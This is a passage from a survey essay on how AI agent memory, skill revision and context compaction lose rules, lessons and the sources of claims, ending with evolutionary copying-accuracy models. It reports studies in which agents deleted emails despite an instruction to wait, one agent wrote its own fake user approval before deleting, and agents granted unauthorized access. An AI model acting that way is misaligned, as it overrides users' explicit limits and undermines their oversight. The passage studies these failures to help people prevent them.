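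This does not conflict with Reflexion, where a written reflection helped more than the record of an attempt. There, the attempt had failed, and the agent needed an explanation of why. The ALFWorld records came from successful attempts, which an agent can simply imitate.

The researchers acknowledge that keeping every example can't work forever, because the examples will eventually be too long to fit in any prompt. A harness could search them and show only a few, but then it would have the same retrieval problem as a large skill library.

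### How the lessons go wrong

The researchers also read the lessons, and found three main kinds of failure.

The model sometimes grouped examples that didn't belong together. After GPT-5.4 had gone through the 19 puzzles ten times, its memory held a single lesson for all six families, which was to find the frame, delete everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. On a new puzzle that only required erasing objects of one color, GPT-5.4 looked for a frame, as in the lesson, and produced an empty grid. It failed all ten test grids, although without memory it had passed all ten with a function of a few lines.

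GPT-5.4 could tell the families apart. When it was allowed to keep raw examples, it eventually stored some from every family, but this took 71 steps and 568 examples. A model that has to merge eight new examples at every step doesn't have that long to sort them.

Lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied. In ALFWorld, some tasks ask the agent to put an object somewhere, and others ask it to clean the object first. The more often the model rewrote its lessons about the simpler task, the more they interfered with the cleaning task. In ScienceWorld, carrying one memory through 15 tasks led to a total score 203 points lower than starting each task with a fresh memory. The carried-over memory also accumulated overgeneralized lessons about five times as fast.

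One lesson about framed puzzles lost details over several rewrites. GPT-5.4 first wrote it from four examples, some of which required mirroring the objects inside the frame, and included the exact formula for doing so. A later version replaced the mirroring with an instruction about recoloring, and the last version replaced that with an instruction about shifting the objects. The steps for finding the frame and clearing everything outside it stayed nearly word for word throughout, probably because every new example repeated them, whereas mirroring appeared in only some examples and nothing prompted the model to keep it.

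The third failure was overfitting. When the researchers kept giving the model puzzles from one family, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. A narrow set of examples can also make a lesson vaguer. GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory 50 times after seeing one puzzle, in which it had to recolor the largest object. Its first lesson included the phrase "max size". By the fiftieth version, the instruction was to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", with no mention of size.

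The researchers showed GPT-5.4 its failures alongside its successes, hoping that it would remove bad lessons. Instead, it treated a recurring bug in its failed code as a deliberate rule and wrote detailed instructions for shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, though none of the puzzles involved anything like this. Sonnet made a similar mistake in the *Metis* experiments when it generalized from failed attempts.

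An agent can sometimes work around bad lessons if it knows not to trust them. In one experiment, an automatic optimizer revised the prompt of a solver whose memory had deteriorated, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt contained instructions to study the examples first and to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint. But an agent that distrusts all of its memory also gets little benefit from the good lessons.

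### Passing a text down a chain

When an agent consolidates its memory, it usually has new examples to work from as well as the old lessons. Other researchers have studied rewriting without new examples. In their experiments, which resemble the game of telephone, a model rewrites a text and passes only the result to the next model in the chain.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item, which Llama-3.1-8B translated to and from Thai, began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. In the tenth round's version, a bus was fined $50,000. In the hundredth, a small car received the $50,000 as compensation after hitting a rock.

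Accuracy fell much more slowly with French than with Thai, which the models probably knew less well. Accuracy also declined when the models only rephrased the text in English, so translation is not the only cause of such errors. Combining several models in the rephrasing chain made the decline steeper. All the models had seven to nine billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about the large models that would manage an agent's memory today.

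Errors in a chain are not purely random. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. They measured each text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity, and found that texts tended to drift toward values the model favored. Borrowing a term from research on human culture, they call these values attractors. To estimate where an attractor lies, they fitted a straight line to the start and end of many chains:

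```
final value = a + s × initial value

position of the attractor = a / (1 − s)
strength of the attractor = 1 − s
```

If *s* is 0, every text ends up with the same value, whatever its starting value. If *s* is close to 1, differences between the original texts mostly survive. For example, if *a* is 300 characters and *s* is 0.4, the attractor is at 500 characters with a strength of 0.6, and a text of 1,000 characters will shrink to 700 by the end of one chain.

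Toxicity had the strongest attractor, which was close to zero, so rude texts quickly became polite. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer. Attraction was weakest when Perez and colleagues asked the model to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, stronger when they asked it to take inspiration from the text, and strongest when they asked it to continue the text.

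An instruction to merge notes into general lessons also gives a model a lot of freedom, so lessons may drift more than simple paraphrases. However, Perez and colleagues measured only general features of a text, and a note could keep its length and tone while losing the fact that made it useful.

Mohamed and colleagues found that translations stayed closer to the original when the prompt explicitly forbade adding, omitting or changing details. Reducing the randomness of the model's output also helped. With French, at the lowest randomness setting, accuracy slipped a little in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same.

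In an earlier experiment, 15 agents passed along a message with instructions to do so "as accurately as possible". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critical review of simulated societies of AI agents, tested the effect of removing that instruction. Without it, the message lost its meaning significantly faster. The result was not significantly different from that of chains in which agents had instructions to be inaccurate, but the difference was close to significant (*p* = 0.079), so the test doesn't show that the two were equally bad.

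The review's main criticism is that such instructions make simulated people unrealistically accurate. A developer who wants a reliable memory would not mind that, and can easily add the instruction to the consolidation prompt. But consolidation is meant to shorten the notes, so a model told to preserve everything still has to choose what to leave out.

### Skills revised without outside feedback

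The skill files that agents use for office work differ from the puzzle lessons and news items, but they can drift too. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, had models write skills for 20 kinds of task and then revise them. In the self-feedback condition, the agent tried out its skill, reviewed its own record and rewrote the skill without outside feedback. In the teacher condition, it could ask questions of a second model, which had access to human-written skills and gave hints without revealing them.

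Zhong and colleagues tested both methods over four rounds in April 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks such as scheduling meetings and filling in court forms. With self-feedback, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. The skills covered no more of the necessary steps than before, and agents that used them strayed further and further from the correct procedure. With a teacher, accuracy rose through all four rounds.

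This test was small, with one model and three kinds of task, and the teacher's advantage didn't hold in the main experiment, where six models wrote skills for all 20 kinds of task. The models had either one round of self-feedback or up to two rounds of questions to the teacher. The skills raised the success rate from 10.2% to 31.1% with self-feedback and to 27.5% with a teacher. Skills that the models never revised reached 30.4%, so one round of self-revision made almost no difference. Skills written by people reached 74.5%.

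Outside information probably matters more than the number of revisions. An agent that reviews its own work can notice a crash or an error message, but if it has misunderstood what a court form requires, it will misread its own record in the same way. EvoSkill and WikiSkill avoided this problem by testing each edit on separate questions and rejecting edits that didn't help. The self-feedback agent didn't have this test, so a harmful revision became the starting point for the next one.

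Showing the model more examples at once did not make up for a lack of feedback. In another test on the same office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each skill in one go from one, three or five examples. Accuracy was 56.7% with one example, 23.3% with three and 27.8% with five. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model left out specific details so that the skill would fit every example. Larger batches had helped GPT-5.4 with the puzzles, but in that test it was updating a memory repeatedly, so larger batches meant fewer rewrites.

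Nearly all of the skills in these experiments were prose. Only 0.3% of those from the self-feedback method included a script, compared with about a third of the skills written by people. The drift therefore shows that written procedures can get worse when they are repeatedly revised, but not whether a script would have held up better if the same model had kept rewriting it.

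## Compaction: the work survives in files while rules are lost

A developer can test a revised skill or lesson before an agent uses it. Compaction leaves less time for testing because it happens during a task, and the agent usually continues from the new summary immediately.

### How the next context is built

Most coding agents compact a conversation when it fills 90 to 95% of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's service can start compacting at a fixed number of tokens, but its *Compaction overview* now recommends that the application decide when to request a summary. The application can then keep the latest turns word for word and summarize only the older ones.

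The model doing the task usually writes the summary too. The coding agent OpenCode's prompt asks for "constraints, or preferences that should persist", while Anthropic's default prompt does not. The harness then builds a new context from its standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.

Some harnesses also reload files. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In the simulation, Claude Code compacts the conversation, then reloads Claude's notes from earlier sessions and the project's instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`, from disk. It does not reload the list of available skills, and the agent keeps only the skills it has already used. A rule in `CLAUDE.md` therefore returns word for word after every compaction, while the same rule typed into the conversation survives only if the summary includes it.

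The longer an agent's history, the less room its summary has for any one rule, because summaries grow much more slowly than the text they replace. Cim, Topcu and colleagues measured this in May 2026 with four now-old open models, in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*. When the history grew 48-fold, from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, the average summary grew only threefold, falling from 48% of the history's length to 3%. When the same model summarized the same history ten times, the summaries also differed more from each other as the history got longer, so whether a detail survives depends partly on chance.

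### An agent that was told to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported that the open-source assistant OpenClaw had started deleting emails from a large inbox despite an instruction to confirm before acting. The deletions reportedly began after a compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The user asked the agent to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, but not to act until told. The harness compacted the context once, at 100,000 tokens. After that, a script sent only messages such as "Keep going", which gave no permission to delete anything.

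The researchers produced 20 summaries in this way and continued from each one five times, for 100 sessions in total. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it. These rates are rough because they come from only 20 different summaries.

The rule disappeared even though the summarizing prompt, which OpenClaw also uses, has a separate heading for "Constraints & Preferences". Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of these 13 sessions, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

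Besides losing rules, a summary can change the task. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions. The summary in the file-service example did the same by listing deletion as the next step.

### Which rules survive

Wang and colleagues also built a larger test, CONPACT, first published in August 2026. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form", and inserted them one at a time into long histories of chat, tool use and web research. A model then summarized each history, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still contained the constraint. The table shows the percentage of constraints that survived when the user had stated them in the first message.

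| Summarizing model | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Anthropic | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Anthropic | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenClaw | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline figure is that compaction preserved 17% of the rules on average, but this includes two simpler methods that don't write a summary and kept almost none of the rules. The figures in the table average about 23%, but that average means little because the same model and prompt can keep 98% of rules in one setting and 7% in another. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because GPT-5.4-mini worked with histories of 220,000 tokens and the other models with 100,000.

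The chat results probably overstate the problem. To make each chat history long enough, the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations. A summarizer could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as no longer in force after so many changes of subject. But each research history for the open models was a single session, and the summaries still lost most of the rules.

A rule's position strongly affected whether it was kept. With the OpenClaw prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the first message of a tool-use history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. When the researchers halved the history, these figures rose to 59%, 70% and 81%. The rules furthest from the summarizing instruction, which comes at the end, gained the most. Users tend to state their rules at the start, where they are most likely to be lost.

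Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive compaction. With Anthropic's prompt on the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly worded rules and 24.1% of rules that the user called important and said applied for the rest of the session. Repeating a rule also helped, although the benefit leveled off by about 30 repetitions.

Rules that people had written for real projects survived somewhat more often than most of the inserted ones. Wang and colleagues found 126 of them in reports of software problems that coding agents later fixed. No summarizer kept more than 28.6%, but this test did not include GPT-5.4-mini. Some rules survived because the agent had repeated them while working, which put a copy nearer the end of the history.

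### Following a rule that is still there

A rule can also fail without any compaction. To measure behavior, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a new request and two possible responses, only one of which followed the rule. Since the model would sometimes choose the right response by chance, they calculated what they call effective retention:

```
effective retention = (compacted − no rule) / (rule added last − no rule)
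```

Each term is the percentage of right choices. For "compacted", the model saw only the summary. For "no rule", it saw the full history without the rule. For "rule added last", it saw the summary followed by the rule. On the tool-use histories with the OpenClaw prompt, the result was (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28%.

With the full history and the rule in its original place, the model chose correctly only 65.1% of the time. It overlooked most rules at the start of 100,000 tokens of text even when they were still there. Compaction made this somewhat worse, but the model did far better with a summary followed by the rule than with the full history. The same was true when the model could write its own response or call a tool. It followed the rule in 31.8% of cases with the summary alone, 73.4% with the full history and 99.7% with the summary followed by the rule.

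### Storing rules separately

Asking for the rules more firmly helps, but most are still lost. When Wang and colleagues extended Anthropic's prompt with an instruction to preserve every continuing rule from the user, retention on the chat histories rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3.

Their better solution keeps the rules out of the summary altogether:

1. After each user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, looks for instructions that should still apply several turns later. It also sees the agent's previous message, so that it can understand phrases like "do that going forward".
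2. It writes each new rule as one sentence and adds it to a list, unless the rule is already there.
3. When the harness compacts the conversation, it adds the list after the summary.

The list contained 90.3% of the rules for chat, 93.7% for tool use and 95.1% for research. With the list, the agent made the right choice in 93.4% to 96.3% of cases. The extra work took at most about 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens.

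The list is prose, but a model writes each rule only once and no later summary can alter it. ACE protects its bullets in a similar way.

The test favored the system, however, because the inserted rules began with "For the rest of this session", the kind of signal the small model looks for. A rule like "don't act until I tell you to" is less explicit. The researchers also don't report results for the rules from real software projects. As they describe it, the system only adds rules, so it could keep enforcing one that the user has withdrawn. It would also miss a rule that appears only in a document the agent reads, because it extracts rules only from the user's messages.

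Other tools rely on the agent to save the rule. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, by default warns the agent to save notes before compaction if it has somewhere to store them, but the agent must recognize on its own that the rule is worth saving.

### Steady scores and missing rules

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this loss entirely. In October 2026, Salle and colleagues reported tests of compaction in OpenCode on three kinds of long task: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models. They varied the threshold for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and about twice at the highest.

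Compacting early made no measurable difference to the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000, did worse at reproducing papers when it compacted early, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Its score on rebuilding programs stayed about the same. The training results varied too much to support a conclusion for any model, and the study used only a few tasks from each benchmark.

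The first message in the program tasks gave the agent three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet and write an original implementation. A judge model checked which rules each summary still stated. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The losses build up as they do when a model keeps merging its notes.

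| Model | Summaries missing all three rules (%) | Summaries missing at least one (%) | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 43 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 90 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80 | 99 | 2.73 |

Some of the rise in rule loss over successive compactions may come from the mix of models. Opus compacted far less often than the GPT models, so the later summaries come mostly from the models that dropped more rules. Judging errors probably don't explain the losses. When one of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand, in most disagreements the judge had counted a missing rule as present.

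Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast between steady scores and missing rules to where each kind of information is stored. The agent's code and results are on disk, so it can reread them after a compaction and see what remains to be done. The rules were only in the conversation. A summarizer focused on continuing the task has little reason to keep them, because an agent can finish a program without knowing that it was supposed to stay off the internet.

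The researchers also tried saving the full history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. This didn't improve scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't measure whether the file helped agents recover lost rules, but an agent has little reason to search for a rule it doesn't know it has lost.

Real conversations show the same pattern in a milder form. The researchers took 44 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code and extracted 269 constraints that still applied when compaction began. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could do or change. A stricter second judge put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, but still found that specifications were lost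 least often.

This 81% is far above CONPACT's 17%, partly because the tests differ. Over a third of the constraints in the real sessions were product specifications, which the summarizer needed anyway. The constraints in those sessions were also part of the work in progress, whereas Wang and colleagues inserted rules that were often unrelated to the surrounding text. The Claude Code sessions are probably closer to everyday use, but losing a third of the limits on an agent's actions is still serious.

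Even when an agent can look facts up again, compaction can make it partly lose track of how far it has got. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld, where an agent can always query the apps again. They allowed only a few thousand tokens of context, far less than Salle and colleagues did. As the limit shrank, the agent solved fewer tasks and its results varied more between runs. When it continued from a compacted history rather than the full one, its first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail, and it repeated more of its earlier calls.

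### Does a missing rule lead to a broken rule?

The inbox experiment suggests that agents are more likely to break a rule when the summary drops it, but the evidence from longer tasks is weak. Salle and colleagues looked at program-building runs in which the agent had broken no rule before its first compaction. For each summary and each rule, they checked whether the agent broke the rule before the next compaction. It did so in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped the rule (0.6%) and in 3 of 1,040 cases where the summary had kept it (0.3%). The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.33).

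In the Claude Code sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Agents broke 7 of the 24 that did, compared with 26 of 137 preserved constraints. This difference points the same way and is also not significant. Compaction cannot explain most of the violations by Claude Opus 4.6 on the program tasks either, because 10 of the 12 runs with violations had broken a rule before any compaction.

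The inbox agent probably did worse because the rule forbade what it would naturally do next. It had a list of unwanted emails, a tool for deleting them and an instruction to continue. An agent rebuilding a program, by contrast, can work for hours without any reason to use the internet. The risk from losing a rule therefore depends heavily on whether the rule forbids the obvious next step.

### A claim without its source

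Compaction and consolidation can also keep a statement but lose its source. Suppose an agent's memory contains "The user lives in Seattle". The agent may update the user's profile if the user said this, but should ask first if it came from someone else's document. Without the source, the agent can't tell which case applies, and the update could be unauthorized even if the statement is true.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, built AuthMem-Bench, a test of this problem with 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but the user states it directly in only one of them. The researchers had seven models write memories from these conversations, using seven sets of instructions, most of which they adapted from existing memory systems.

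In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unauthorized claim became a memory that appeared to have the user's authority. In the remaining combination, the model stored none of the unauthorized claims. This count doesn't measure how often the problem occurred. On average, the models left out 74.0% of the unauthorized claims, stored 8.2% with their limits intact and stored 17.8% with too much authority. They therefore lost the limits on about two-thirds of the claims they kept.

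A model could have a low error rate because it remembered little. When the researchers required the models to store the claim, the share of cases in which they gave it too much authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. That share fell to 9.9% when the researchers also told the models to record who had made the claim, how certain that person was and whether the user had endorsed it.

The researchers then gave the memories to agents and asked them to do a task that depended on the claim. The table shows how often the agents acted on the claim, averaged over the same seven models.

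| What the memory contained | Acted without authority (%) | Acted with authority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| The claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| The claim with a correct authority label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| The source in words and a correct label | 2.7 | 53.9 |

The agents acted equally often with and without authority when they were given only the claim. The warning made them act less often in both situations, so it didn't help them tell the two apart. Labels helped, although GPT-5.4 mini still acted without authority in 33.1% of cases when it had a correct label but no description of the source.

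The labels can be assigned automatically. In the complete system, Qwen3.7-Max identified the message that best supported each memory, and ordinary code then labeled the memory according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing and using the memories, unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while the number of authorized tasks completed barely changed, from 139 to 140.

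The number of completed tasks was low because Gemini had stored only 256 of the 350 claims that the user had stated directly. Labels can't restore missing claims or side constraints. If a summary had dropped "ask before deleting anything", labeling every remaining line would show which ones came from the user but wouldn't bring that instruction back.

### A remark that becomes a fact

Rewriting can also remove doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on casual remarks, for example that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. In all five wordings Kwon tried, both products turned the remark into a flat statement that Alice was an administrator. A store that kept each message verbatim avoided this.

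Kwon then gave such statements to agents that controlled access to a system. Alice was only a viewer, but when the memory contained a plain statement that she was an administrator, five models granted every request that an administrator could make but a viewer could not. Attributing the claim to a user changed the result for only one model, and adding a false reference to an official record changed it for none. When the statement was that Alice was "probably" an administrator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 granted none of these requests, while three older models still granted some.

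This can cause harm even when nobody lies. Kwon also tested conversations in which Alice really had been an administrator but later lost the role. Both products stored the correction if it appeared in the same conversation, and the agent then made no mistakes. When the correction happened elsewhere, the old remark remained as an undated fact, and the agent granted 69% of the requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

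An "unverified" tag next to a confident statement did not reliably stop the agents from acting on it. Telling them not to trust the memory prevented the wrong decisions, but only because they referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. The labels in AuthMem-Bench probably worked better because they distinguished between memories and showed what each could authorize.

Preserving the original doubt worked better than adding a warning later. When Kwon told the summarizing model to keep expressions of uncertainty, wrong approvals fell from 45% to 10%, and agents still acted on statements that had been confident from the start. That instruction doesn't protect against someone who writes a confident lie, but giving the agent a reliable staff directory to check did. The three models in that test made every decision correctly. These were small, artificial scenarios, so they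 show how the error happens but not how common it is.

### Whether newer models solve the problem

Salle and colleagues raise the possibility that better models might write better summaries, and their results offer some support. GPT-5.4 lost fewer rules than the older GPT-5.3-Codex, and its scores held up better after many compactions. But the researchers could not tell whether it wrote better summaries or had more training in continuing from them. GPT-5.4 still lost at least one rule in 90% of its summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, but it comes from a different company, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a model's age.

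Larger context windows help more directly, because an agent that never fills its window doesn't need to compact. Salle and colleagues expected that the million-token models would rarely have compacted on these tasks at the usual threshold. Longer tasks would bring the problem back. Wang and colleagues found that rules at the start of a long history are the most likely to disappear.

Results from newer models are mixed. In AuthMem-Bench, GPT-5.5 gave too much authority to only 5.2% of the unauthorized claims, the lowest rate of the seven models. But it stored only 11.2% of the claims, so it made the mistake with nearly half of those it kept. Newer models do seem to notice doubt more reliably when they read it, though they can't notice it if an earlier summary has removed it. In Kwon's tests, GPT-5.4 granted only 5% of requests on the basis of hearsay, which most of the other models often accepted.

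None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so it isn't clear how often those models lose rules. A harness that reloads the user's rules from a file avoids this loss whichever model writes the summary.

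## How copying accuracy limits what selection can preserve

If a summary omits a rule, the omission affects only one agent's task. But if other agents start from that agent's files, they also lack the rule, and their own copies may lose more. Selection can offset these losses, because agents with a useful lesson may leave more copies. Whether the lesson spreads or disappears depends on which effect is larger, and simple arithmetic is enough to compare them.

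### Separating selection from transmission

Evolution by selection needs a population whose members vary, offspring that resemble their parents, and some variants that leave more offspring than others. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, an article on human cooperation, takes these conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin and notes that they don't require genes, since learning from others can also make offspring resemble their parents. Agents could meet all three, because their notes and programs differ, a new agent can start with another's files, and developers will probably run more copies of the agents that do well.

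In 1970 George Price published an equation that divides any change in such a population into two parts. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, write it in roughly this form:

```
w̄ · Δz̄  =  Cov(w, z)  +  E(w · Δz)
            selection     transmission
```

*z* is an agent's value for some trait, such as 1 if it has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the number of copies the agent leaves. A bar means the population average, so Δ*z̄* is the change in the average of *z* from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if agents with the trait leave more copies. In the last term, Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between an agent and its copies, and E is the average over all agents.

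*Price's equation made clear* explains that the transmission term covers everything except selection. This term is negative if copies tend to lose the trait, but it can be positive, for example if agents improve their notes before passing them on.

### One trait in a hundred agents

Suppose ten of 100 agents have learned to fetch every page of results from the file service. Each leaves 1.2 copies on average, and each of the other 90 leaves 1.0, so the ten leave 12 copies and the others leave 90, for a total of 102. Suppose also that some copies lose the trait and that no other agent picks it up.

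If 99% of the copies retain the trait, 11.88 of the 102 have it, and its share rises from 10% to about 11.6%. If only 80% retain it, 9.6 have it, and its share falls to about 9.4%. The table shows the separate effects of selection and imperfect copying, calculated with Price's equation, in percentage points.

| Retention | Selection | Transmission | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | +1.76 | −0.12 | +1.65 |
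| 80% | +1.76 | −2.35 | −0.59 |

Selection favors the trait equally in both cases. With 80% retention the trait still declines, because copying removes it faster than selection adds it.

The gap widens over time. With 99% retention, the trait's share is 38% after ten generations and 94% after fifty, while with 80% retention it is 6% after ten and 1% after fifty. These are averages, and in a population of only 100 agents, chance could also eliminate the trait or help it spread.

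To find the general condition, let *p* be the trait's share, *w* the number of copies that an agent with the trait leaves (compared with 1 for the others), and *r* the retention rate. The next generation's share is:

```
p′ = w·r·p / (1 + (w − 1)·p)
```

When the trait is rare, *p* is close to zero and the denominator is close to 1, so the share is multiplied by about *w* × *r* in each generation. A rare trait spreads only if its advantage times its retention exceeds 1. In the example, the trait spreads at 99% retention (1.2 × 0.99 = 1.188) but declines at 80% (1.2 × 0.80 = 0.96). An advantage of 1.2 requires retention above 83%, and one of 1.05 requires more than 95%.

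A trait that spreads doesn't reach every agent. As it becomes common, agents with the trait mostly compete with each other, so selection does less for it, while copying keeps removing it at the same rate. Setting *p′* equal to *p* gives the share at which the two effects balance:

```
p* = (w·r − 1) / (w − 1) = 0.188 / 0.2 = 94%
```

Many side constraints give an agent no advantage, and a rule to ask before deleting files might make it slower. If *w* is 1, the selection term is zero and every loss is permanent. Counting one descendant per agent in each generation, 61% of the lineages that started with the rule would still have it after 50 generations with 99% retention. With 80% retention, 11% would still have it after only ten generations.

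An average of 17% of rules survived compaction in the CONPACT tests. A trait retained at that rate in each generation would need a nearly sixfold advantage to spread. However, the tests measured whether a summary stated a rule, not whether a new agent followed it, so 17% is not a rate per generation.

Checking the copies helps if a failed check leads to another attempt. Suppose a harness tests each new copy and, if the trait is missing, tries once more with the same 80% chance of success. Retention rises to 96%, and the trait spreads. Discarding the failed copies alone would not be enough, because agents with the trait would still contribute only 0.96 working copies each.

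### Lessons with many parts

The function `delete_matching` works only if it requests the next page, passes on the marker, stops at the right point and asks the user. If a lesson has ten such parts and each has a 99% chance of being copied correctly, all ten survive about 90% of the time. At 80%, all ten survive about 11% of the time, and the lesson spreads only if agents that have it leave more than nine times as many copies as agents without it.

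For a lesson with *L* parts, each retained with probability *q*, the condition becomes *w* × *q*^*L* > 1. The longest lesson that selection can maintain therefore has about this many parts:

```
L < ln(w) / (1 − q)
```

With an advantage of 1.2, selection can preserve a lesson of up to about 18 parts at 99% retention and 182 parts at 99.9%. At 80% retention, even a one-part lesson is lost.

The chemist Manfred Eigen found this limit in 1971 while studying how self-copying molecules could evolve. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* describes his error threshold as a limit on how much information a genome can store at a given mutation rate. Below the threshold, the fittest sequence settles at a stable share of the population, given by the same formula that produced the 94% above. When the error rate passes the threshold, the population loses that sequence and drifts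 among all possible sequences, according to *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*.

*Hypercycle* describes a puzzle that the threshold creates about the origin of life. Early molecules copied themselves inaccurately, so they had to be short. Copying more accurately would have required proteins, but a molecule long enough to encode a protein would have exceeded the length limit. Agents don't face this problem, because a computer copies their files exactly, however long they are. The files also don't have to contain instructions for building the computer. The threshold applies to agents only where a model rewrites the material or interprets it.

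Eigen's formula also assumes that every part has the same chance of being lost, independently of the others. A model that shortens a note may drop a whole paragraph, or nearly always keep the procedure but lose the rule. A developer can also keep the original file and restore it after a bad rewrite.

The classic threshold also depends on Eigen's unusually harsh assumption that one sequence has the highest fitness and all others are equally worse (*Quasispecies Made Simple*). Most lessons, however, work equally well in many forms. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* studies the equivalent for RNA, treating all sequences that fold into the same shape as equally fit. If half the copying changes in the ten-part lesson are harmless, 80% accuracy per part becomes 90% effective retention per part, and the lesson needs an advantage of about 2.9 instead of 9.3.

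Once copying errors pass the threshold, agents' notes would probably drift in a consistent direction rather than at random. In experiments where a model repeatedly rewrote a text, the texts moved toward the length and tone that the model tended to produce. A population of agents could therefore lose its useful lessons while its notes became more alike.

### Copying instructions and copying results

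Errors build up more slowly if each generation copies the instructions for making something instead of the finished product. Richard Dawkins, the biologist who coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that people copy, gives an example from his childhood in TIME's *The Selfish Meme* (1999). His father taught him to fold a paper boat, a Chinese junk, and he taught his friends at school, where the skill spread quickly. His father had learned it during a similar craze at the same school 25 years earlier.

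A child learning to fold a paper junk, a type of boat, learns a series of steps. If one child makes a crooked fold, the next can still tell where the fold should go. A child copying a drawing of a finished junk would have no steps to go by and might copy a crooked line as drawn.

*Evolution and Memes* (Blackmore, 2001) calls these two methods "copy-the-instruction" and "copy-the-product". Its example is a new pumpkin soup, which a friend could make from a written recipe or by tasting the soup and guessing how to cook it. A cook's mistake spoils only one soup if everyone copies the recipe, but it can affect every later soup if each cook works from the previous cook's. Blackmore thinks this makes copying instructions the better evolutionary strategy, but she regards that as an idea to test.

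Both stored programs and prose notes can serve as recipes. If an agent misreads a note but leaves it unchanged, it may fail its task, but the next agent still gets the original wording. If the agent rewrites the note to match what it did, later agents get the misreading instead. Mistakes and incidental details can also be passed on when an agent summarizes a session that began with another summary, or when a model extracts a workflow from the record of a finished task. For example, one procedure for searching a shop kept a single user's request to sort by price.

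Code's advantage here is mostly that models leave it alone, and a developer could give prose the same protection by making the notes read-only.

### Lessons that a model can reconstruct

In the folding example, the child who corrects a crooked fold is adding something that the teacher didn't show. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that one item can cause another very similar item without the second being a copy. People who see a five-pointed star can draw it well from memory because they already know what a star looks like. They do much worse with a random scribble because they have to rely on the original.

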